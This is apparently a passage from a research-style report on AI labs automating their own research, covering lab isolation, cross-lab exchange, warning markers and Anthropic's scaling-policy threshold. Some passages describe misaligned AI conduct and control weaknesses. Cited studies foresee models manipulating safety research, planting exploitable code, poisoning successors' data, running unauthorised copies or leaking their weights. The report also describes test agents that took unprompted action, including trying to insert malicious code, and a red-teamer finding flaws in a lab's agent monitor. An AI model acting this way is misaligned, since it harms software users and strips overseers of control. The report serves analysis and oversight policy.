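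Anthropic's merged code has at least passed whatever review the company requires. Its staff disagree about the code's quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by spring 2026. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, but a Claude model judged whether they succeeded. Those judgments can't show whether a colleague will be able to build on the code next year, and the judge may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code.

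### Programming and mathematics

Outside the labs, the clearest acceleration is in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability and found that it had on three. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately trained models on both subjects, and both can be checked automatically.

The fourth measure, an index built from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML also asks for working code, but it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on those conditions. If that explains the difference, the acceleration may not even extend to all programming, as Reed would expect if models improve mainly at what they practise. Epoch AI adds that it has only about a year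 of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

Another weakness of benchmarks is that somebody already knows the answers, which isn't true of discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Outsiders can easily confirm results in these fields by checking that an attack works, a proof holds or a program runs faster. But a count of discoveries can mislead, because it also rises when more people start looking or reporting gets easier, and minor results count as much as major ones unless somebody weights them. Counts also can't cover fields where confirming a result takes years, such as the long-term effects of a drug.

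Programmers outside the labs have clearly changed how they work. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and that users of its Claude Code tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. GitHub recorded about a billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Like Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, this increase is a flawed measure of useful work, because an agent may save its work in many small steps or write things nobody needs. Kwa gives examples from METR's own staff, including a tool for visualising a project's dependencies that no one would have written by hand.

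The value of this activity has become harder to measure as the tools have improved. METR's 2025 trial could compare work with and without AI because developers agreed to do some tasks without it. By 2026, according to Kwa, developers preferred using AI so strongly that METR couldn't run such a trial. Survey respondents estimated a gain of about twofold, but METR no longer had an experiment to check their estimates against.

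### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security shows how a gain inside a laboratory reaches other people's systems. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for weaknesses in some of the world's most important software, Mythos Preview found at least ten thousand serious flaws. No customer had to reorganise its work for the model to find them, but patching them soon became the slow step.

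Similar work went faster inside Anthropic. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's own systems, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The Anthropic engineer who supervised the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But with someone else's software, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, check that the repair breaks nothing and release a new version, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. If maintainers together fixed a thousand flaws a month, they would take ten months to clear the findings from those first weeks.

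Anthropic has a smaller version of this problem. As its engineers produced more code, human review became the bottleneck, so the company added an automatic Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before release, which means it would have missed about two thirds. A firm with one codebase can change its review process when it likes, but thousands of separate software projects would each have to decide to trust a similar tool.

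### Revenue and output

Revenue is a tougher test than a benchmark, since a laboratory can't train a model on it directly. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so their combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Two companies of equal size growing 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year would together grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the next.

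Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to about 4.4-fold at an annual rate by the third quarter of 2026, although METR's estimate of doubled progress inside the company covers the same months. The most likely explanation is that the models behind METR's estimate weren't on sale, so customers couldn't pay for the improvement. Limited chips or stronger competition could also have held sales back. Whatever the cause, the faster progress inside the company wasn't visible in its third-quarter revenue.

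There is still little direct sign of gains in the economy as a whole. The best evidence remains the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which nine in ten reported no effect. Most of the three years it covers came before the agents that changed programming, so it is a poor guide to 2026.

A large gain in one line of work can also barely show up in national figures. If writing software makes up 3% of an economy's costs and AI doubles programmers' productivity, the economy could produce the same output with about 1.5% fewer resources. Spread over two years, that is less than a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in growth could hide. The 1.5% would be an overestimate if programmers used some of the time saved to write code that nobody would have paid for.

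### Which view this favours

Each of the four camps can find some support in this evidence. Reed's view, that AI gets good at what it can practise and check, best explains why programming and mathematics advanced first. WeirdML supports it slightly, and it also fits the fact that the agents' safety result didn't carry over to larger models. But the evidence so far doesn't test his stronger claim, that broad ability has to come from work in the economy. A laboratory might solve learning on the job next year through the same kind of checkable research that is now speeding up.

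Lab-first writers would expect progress to speed up with no visible bottleneck, labs to hold back their best models, and outsiders to find out months later. METR reported all three, but they belong to the early part of the lab-first forecast, and slower forecasts include them too. The lab-first view also requires AI to master everything else soon after it masters AI research, and an index of well-specified tasks can't measure how long that would take.

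The economic camp expects better models to bring in money that buys more chips, and this is happening inside the AI companies. Factories and other firms have yet to show much of a return. Patching supports the fourth view, because organisations became the slow step as soon as AI sped up the rest. Anthropic partly agrees, and expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to set the pace of change for most people even if AI development became fully automatic. But the fourth view originally predicted that large effects would take decades, and about a year of faster progress is too short to tell a slow spread from one that has barely begun.

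The pattern may come partly from what people measure. Benchmarks exist for tasks that a computer can mark, so an acceleration will appear there first whether or not it is happening elsewhere. Even these benchmarks are becoming too easy to measure progress. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set of timed tasks, which left METR unable to say how much better it was than earlier models, and Anthropic's index is nearing its limit in the same way. METR warns that its estimate may be too high because the index favours checkable tasks, but also that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Nobody keeps a comparable index of how well firms are run or how good the advice to ministers is, so a large improvement in either could go unrecorded for years.

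## Is a self-improving system inside one lab isolated at all?

Comparing progress inside a laboratory with progress outside it assumes a boundary between the two. But a laboratory has staff, suppliers, rivals and customers, and AI systems already do much of its work. Some of these connections are much stronger than others, so a laboratory can be nearly closed to hospitals and quite open to its competitors. Many takeoff stories assume a firmer boundary, in which AI improves itself on the laboratory's own machines and only later makes contact with the world. In Bostrom's four phases, for example, the system has to talk or hack its way out.

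### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a very strict kind of isolation, in which an "Oracle AI" does nothing except answer questions. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future towards goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at limiting what the system could do. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

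The central difficulty with isolating an oracle is that it is useful only if people act on its answers. Even if its computer is locked in a vault, it affects the world when people take a drug it recommends or run a program it writes.

The owners could instead limit how much the oracle can communicate, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can pick one option out of $2^{20}$, or about a million, but the oracle can't propose anything that people hadn't already listed. This removes much of the danger but also much of the value. A page of computer code carries far more information, and its readers may not be able to tell everything the code will do.

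This matters especially for AI research, because the people reading the answers build the next model. If they ask for a better training method and then use it, the oracle has shaped its successor without leaving its computer. Staff can test whether the method makes training cheaper, but it is much harder to test whether it also changes how the new model will behave in situations nobody has tried. So even a perfectly confined AI could take part in recursive self-improvement, with people carrying each gain from one generation to the next.

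### What AI systems do inside the laboratories

AI labs today give their systems far more freedom than an oracle would have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. These include AI research, writing training code, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining core systems. Other authors count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues reject that limit because a model that answers customers' questions may also be writing the code that trains its successor.

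Some of this work is very close to the centre of model development. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code, and another copy of Claude checks it. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days.

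People still decide what the systems work on. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Staff therefore still play part of the role that an oracle's readers would. But they don't carry out each step themselves, and they may see a change only after an agent has written and tested it.

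This makes the laboratory the first institution the loop interacts with. Claude has changed how Anthropic's employees deal with one another. One wrote that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour made them a little more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but each request is a lost chance to work with a person. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so they show little about how common these feelings are.

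Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. If so, two laboratories with the same model and chips could improve at different speeds because one is better managed.

### Insider access

Because the agents do this work, Sarma and colleagues already treat them as a security problem. The agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and someone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future systems. Tampering with an agent that writes training code could affect every model the laboratory makes afterwards, whereas stealing a model gives the thief only that model.

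Charnock and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A compromised or misaligned model could manipulate safety research, add weaknesses to code that an attacker could later exploit, or poison the data that trains its successors. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds cases that need no outside attacker, in which a model might run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers or leak its own code. These are predictions about more advanced systems. IAPS also judges that the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop the most capable attackers, such as governments.

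David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that any agent had exploited them, and a company that invites such tests can fix the flaws found.

An AI system can also act outside the lab without anyone deciding that it should. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing in July 2026 had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project, though the institute knows of no real-world harm.

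### Ideas leave more easily than models

A lab's isolation also depends on how well it keeps its discoveries secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, compare research ideas with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

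The study identifies 44 ways an idea could leak. The experts it consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversation or a spy recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. There were only 20 experts, and their feasibility ratings don't show how often ideas actually leak.

The value of an idea depends on who gets it. Someone without enough chips, data and engineers can do little with a stolen training recipe except sell it, but a rival frontier laboratory has all three. The value also fades once others discover the same thing, sometimes within weeks. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a laboratory that got every idea eight months late would need about twice the leader's compute to match it. That is a serious handicap, but a rich company could afford the extra compute.

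A laboratory could isolate itself further. RAND's two highest levels of protection involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a laboratory may need the state's help to reach them. The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means that each person and each computer has access to only part of what the laboratory knows. This conflicts with automated research, where an agent tracing a fault through thousands of training jobs is useful partly because it can look anywhere. A laboratory that restricted each agent to a small compartment would leak less but would probably improve its models more slowly.

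### Two laboratories that amplify each other's gains

Exchange between laboratories can affect whether gains from self-improvement grow. Burtsev's reproduction number is above 1 when small gains grow from cycle to cycle. He extends it to several laboratories by adding the share of each one's gains that raises research productivity at the others, and finds that a group can amplify gains even if every member's own number is below 1.

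In this made-up example, two laboratories, A and B, each reproduce 0.7 of a gain internally and pass 0.4 of it to the other. The table follows a gain of size 1 that starts in A, assuming the fastest case in Burtsev's model, where each cycle multiplies gains by the full amount.

| Development cycle | A, if it exchanges nothing | A, with exchange | B, with exchange | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
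| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

In cycle 2, for instance, A's gain is 0.7 of its own 0.70 plus 0.4 of B's 0.40, or 0.65. The pair's total gain is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 each cycle, so it grows by 10%, while a sealed laboratory's gain would almost vanish. Anyone watching only A would see its gain shrink for two cycles, then recover and pass its original size in cycle 8, with no sign that the recovery came through a competitor.

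The exchange has to go both ways. If A passes on a share $p$ and B returns a share $q$, and each reproduces 0.7 internally, the combined number is

$$R = 0.7 + \sqrt{pq}$$

When $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0, $R$ stays at 0.7, so a rival that copies a leader and gives nothing back can catch up without making the pair self-amplifying. With $p$ at 0.4 and $q$ at 0.2, $R$ is 0.98, just below the threshold of 1. More participants can make up for weaker links. Five laboratories that each reproduce 0.7 internally and pass 0.1 to each of the other four also reach an $R$ of 1.1.

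Gains can travel between real laboratories by several routes:

- **Staff.** The companies recruit from the same pool of researchers, who take what they know to their next employer.
- **Papers and talk.** Some methods appear in publications and at conferences, and others come up in conversation.
- **Shared tools.** Laboratories reuse the same open-source software and depend on some of the same infrastructure. Sharing can also get in the way. GitHub's chief operating officer has said that the company is working very hard to add capacity for all the new code.
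- **Model access.** A company that sells its coding agent may be selling rivals part of its own speed-up. They can also learn from how a released model behaves, and once one company had shown that reasoning models work, the others knew what to aim for.

The companies evidently think such transfers matter, since Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is a reason to redact METR's report only if rivals could use the details.

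Nobody has measured the shares, though, and adding them together may overstate the effect, because B gains nothing from a trick of A's that it has already found. If every laboratory's agents tend to propose similar ideas, as Nathan Lambert argues, many of the gains they exchange will be duplicates.

Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the industry. The table shows research effort relative to a common baseline. The two thresholds represent roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

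| | Closed laboratories | Open exchange | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reproduction numbers at the start | Leader at 1, others below | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Exchange | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before a gain feeds back | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years to the first threshold | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Further years to the second | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

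Open exchange gives the shortest gap between the thresholds, even with the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories have. Burtsev's inputs are all illustrative, and a closed leader with a much higher internal number would have done better. The result shows that exchange can outweigh effort, but it isn't evidence that it does so in today's industry.

### What is left of the lab-first view

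The escape in Bostrom's third phase is the part of his scenario that least resembles what happens in today's laboratories, since an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster to repair a fault. A misaligned agent would therefore start with many of the permissions that Bostrom's system had to gain. It would also be working among people and programs that check some of what it does.

Labs keep secrets from the public much better than from rivals, who can hire their staff. When a company releases a model, outsiders can find its faults and press for repairs. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they have no such opportunity when a model is used only internally, and information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. In January 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that evidence about automated AI research depends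 almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

Contact with most of the economy could also come late. Giving agents insider access doesn't require a new chip plant or a hospital's cooperation, and neither does exchange between laboratories. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date set by the constitution.

Whether one laboratory could accelerate alone depends on its own reproduction number. If that is above 1, the laboratory could stop publishing, lock down its staff and keep accelerating, as lab-first writers expect. If only the group's number is above 1, the laboratory would stop accelerating if it cut itself off. In the example with two laboratories, A, the leader, would fall from 1.1 back to 0.7 if it did this.

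The published calibrations put AI research near the threshold, but they can't distinguish an isolated lab from one that learns from others. They draw on efficiency trends across many developers' models, and those developers were learning from one another throughout. Some of the measured gains must have come from that exchange, so a lab that fully sealed itself off could be further below the threshold than the estimates imply.

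## How would anyone recognise the point, and could they act in time?

If several laboratories amplify one another's gains, AI research could pass the threshold for acceleration without any single company's records showing it. Other proposed markers range from world output to the share of research that AI does by itself. A marker can serve as a warning only if it changes while there is still time to respond and the people who could respond are able to check it.

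### Output and energy

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Anyone can test for this with public statistics. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and needs more than 20 years to double, so even one year at 19% would be unmistakable.

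The test is better for judging how fast a takeoff was than for warning of one. A slow takeoff would give people several years of extraordinary growth in which to react, but in a fast one the first sign might be the one-year doubling, and statisticians could confirm that doubling only once it was over.

Kokotajlo objected to this use of output in a 2020 essay. He argued that the date that matters is when people can no longer do much to reduce the danger, which could be well before growth speeds up. For instance, a laboratory might hand its research to a badly aligned system a year or more before any of the system's inventions reached a factory.

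His argument is strongest if self-improvement can advance far inside one laboratory. If Reed is right that general ability comes from working in the economy, AI would have to do a lot of paid work before it became very capable, so output should rise earlier. Output therefore gives the most warning in the cases where people would have had the most time to act anyway.

Energy use has a similar drawback. Power stations take years to build, so energy use would hardly move during an intelligence explosion that ran on existing chips, although it does include activity that nobody sells, which GDP misses. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, covered whether AI progress might speed up until each year brought as much improvement as the previous three, and what might follow, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year.

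### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

AI companies can watch their own research, which should change before world output does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its current version, in force since July, has a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

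- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has kept up, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, and not to more staff or compute.
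- The trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean 81-fold growth. If compute only tripled in that year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold.

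In its first safety framework, published in 2023, OpenAI warned of a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The April 2025 version sets two levels for this capability. A model reaches the lower level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The higher level is fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

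Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also had two levels. At one, AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the other, AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

Anthropic's line comes much earlier than OpenAI's higher level. A laboratory that moved at five times its 2024 pace for three months would have made 15 months of progress at the old rate before it met OpenAI's rule. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" without specifying a pace, so it could set the line early or late.

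### Scales of automation

Other markers track who does the research rather than how fast it goes. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that scientists in China proposed in September 2026. At the lower levels, people lead the work. At the higher levels, a system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Eventually it improves its own method of self-improvement, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement.

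Existing examples are modest. In one experiment this year, a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds improving a language model with 30 billion parameters. It used the results of each round to change its approach to the next, and the model's benchmark score rose slightly. The proposal for the scale also calls for a reliable way to tell whether such a system is becoming more capable or just exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

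Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told Live Science that the scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. Peter Bentley of University College London thinks the idea is nonsense unless a system can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection resembles Reed's, but it applies to full independence, since a laboratory could speed up its work a great deal while people still supplied the chips and did some of the testing.

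Sarma and colleagues at RAND classify the kinds of work through which AI contributes to its own improvement, and pair this taxonomy with policies meant to work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow. That approach is sensible if nobody can predict when the change will come, though such a taxonomy gives no date on which to act.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

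The index moves early, but it measures the share of tasks that AI leads, which can differ from AI's contribution to progress. If the tasks still led by people limit the pace of research, AI could lead 90% of the work and the laboratory might still be far from a self-sustaining acceleration. The laboratory could also cross that threshold at a much lower percentage if the automated tasks were the ones that had been limiting the pace.

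The table compares the markers by when each would register, relative to the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

| Marker | What it measures | When it would register |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's test | Growth of world output | Well after the start, or at the end of a fast takeoff |
| METR's energy question | Yearly change in world energy use | After, once industry is growing |
| Anthropic's doubling | Pace of AI progress | Before, if forecasts are right; during, if it relies on benchmarks |
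| OpenAI's higher level (2025) | Fivefold pace, or a superhuman research agent | During, several months in |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2025) | Faster progress than before, or full automation of a team | Probably during |
| Five-level scale | How far a system directs its own improvement | Gradually, with no single date |
| RAND's taxonomy | Kinds of self-improvement work | At no particular time |
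| Anthropic's index | Share of research tasks that AI leads | Before, but with no known critical value |

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The new text described compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress itself. That is a much higher bar because, by the rule of thumb Kwa borrows, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

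In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported the model automating a major field, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

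The partial speed-up that METR said was missing in May became the main issue in the autumn. In its November review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra of METR said, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already reached "dramatic acceleration".

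Her reading is understandable, because METR's findings closely match the policy's three conditions: that the pace has doubled, that this is mostly because of AI, and that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the line depends on which pace the doubling is measured against. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past one. But the policy also requires a comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI's help, which hiring or other changes may have raised. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. On this stricter reading, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 to cross the line. At the top of METR's range, where the pace is 3, the same calculation puts it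 at 2.1 times the pace without AI, so Anthropic would have crossed the line even on the stricter reading.

Anthropic settled the question in the prospectus for its upcoming sale of shares to the public, where it had to describe the risks to investors. On 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

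The company based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The clearest statement may have appeared in the prospectus because investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading.

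Including expectations in the rule allows an earlier warning, since benchmark scores reflect past research. But outsiders can't check those expectations, because Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind or estimate how much acceleration they would bring, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it couldn't publish. Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would soon share its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

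If the July models did cross the threshold, about 17 weeks passed before Anthropic told the public. At twice the old pace, the company would have made about eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

### What laboratories could publish

Better data would shorten the delay. Cunningham and colleagues consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide their research spending, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI. They ask the companies for:

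- the compute used to train each model since 2024, including post-training, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of model;
- staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and senior people separate from junior ones;
- the compute that goes to experiments and to running AI researchers, by research area and over time;
- total research spending each year, with a price index so that outsiders can tell more research from more expensive research;
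- trials of how much a more capable model adds to a researcher's output, and results for AI working alone on real training problems;
- interviews with staff about where AI is still weak;
- spending on data, revenue over time, and how much more cheaply a company can raise money when its models improve.

They would also like data linking AI use on particular tasks to the output of ordinary firms. This data would help show whether gains were reaching the economy, but laboratories alone can't supply all of it.

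An example with made-up numbers shows why the spending shares matter. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the (logarithmic) growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose staff and experimental compute both triple in a year, while the compute that runs AI researchers grows 100-fold. If that compute is 2% of spending, total effort grows about 3.2-fold, barely more than staff and experimental compute. If it is a sixth of spending, total effort grows 5.4-fold. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in either case. The return to research is then about 0.94 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, which is a large difference for a calculation meant to show whether a product is above or below 1. OpenAI has reported 100-fold growth of this kind, but nobody outside the company knows what share of spending it represents.

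Anthropic redacted much of METR's report because the figures most useful to outsiders would also be the most useful to rivals. Publishing headcounts and spending shares would help rivals less, since they reveal little about how a better algorithm works. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting even on how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how often an improvement comes from an AI's idea.

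Anthropic has asked other companies to publish figures like those in its automation index. It acknowledges that there are no standard methods yet and that laboratories may end up using AI to judge AI's work. A legislature could also demand the data without making them public. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members of Congress should read METR's full report.

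### What a company does at its own threshold

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to stop when it meets the threshold. It lists steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plan includes ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and public risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

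The plan also calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. This addresses a risk the company described to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, or roughly one for every five million decisions, so people depend on the monitors to select almost everything they see.

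Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target, the company had built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. This protects against misuse by customers but does little about a self-improvement loop inside the company.

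The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A company at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a powerful state, or an insider such as its own chief executive, couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI might by then be doing much of the safety research, the company should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic will not commit to meeting these standards alone, though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

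In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what others did. It argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who was not at the company when it made the earlier commitments, advocated the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi welcomed Anthropic's openness about the change but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between laboratories and governments harder.

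A threshold that triggers reports and research is a weaker safeguard than one that triggers a halt. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit under the revised policy, but that decision now rests on its judgement under commercial pressure.

### Six weeks and a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed.

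In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

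The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. One likely reason is that staff and agents can continue smaller experiments with existing models when a large training run stops. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. These claims are compatible, because one company could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks without much change in when somebody builds a dangerous system.

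Amodei's other measure targets recursive self-improvement more directly, by delaying a new frontier model's work on future models. He called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Anthropic now waits 14 days before allowing such work, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

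In Ord's argument about generation times, a waiting period sets a minimum length for each turn. In the earlier example, where ability doubles with every turn and each turn takes half as long as the last until it reaches the minimum, raising that minimum from one month to three makes ability about 500 times lower after three years. A 90-day rule could therefore greatly slow a real explosion, even if it did little at today's pace. The 14-day rule adds much less delay, since a large training run can itself take three months or more.

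The floor would also have gaps. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, part of which could overlap with preparations for the next training run. A company could also improve an existing model through many small rounds of post-training, so somebody would have to decide when it counted as a new frontier model.

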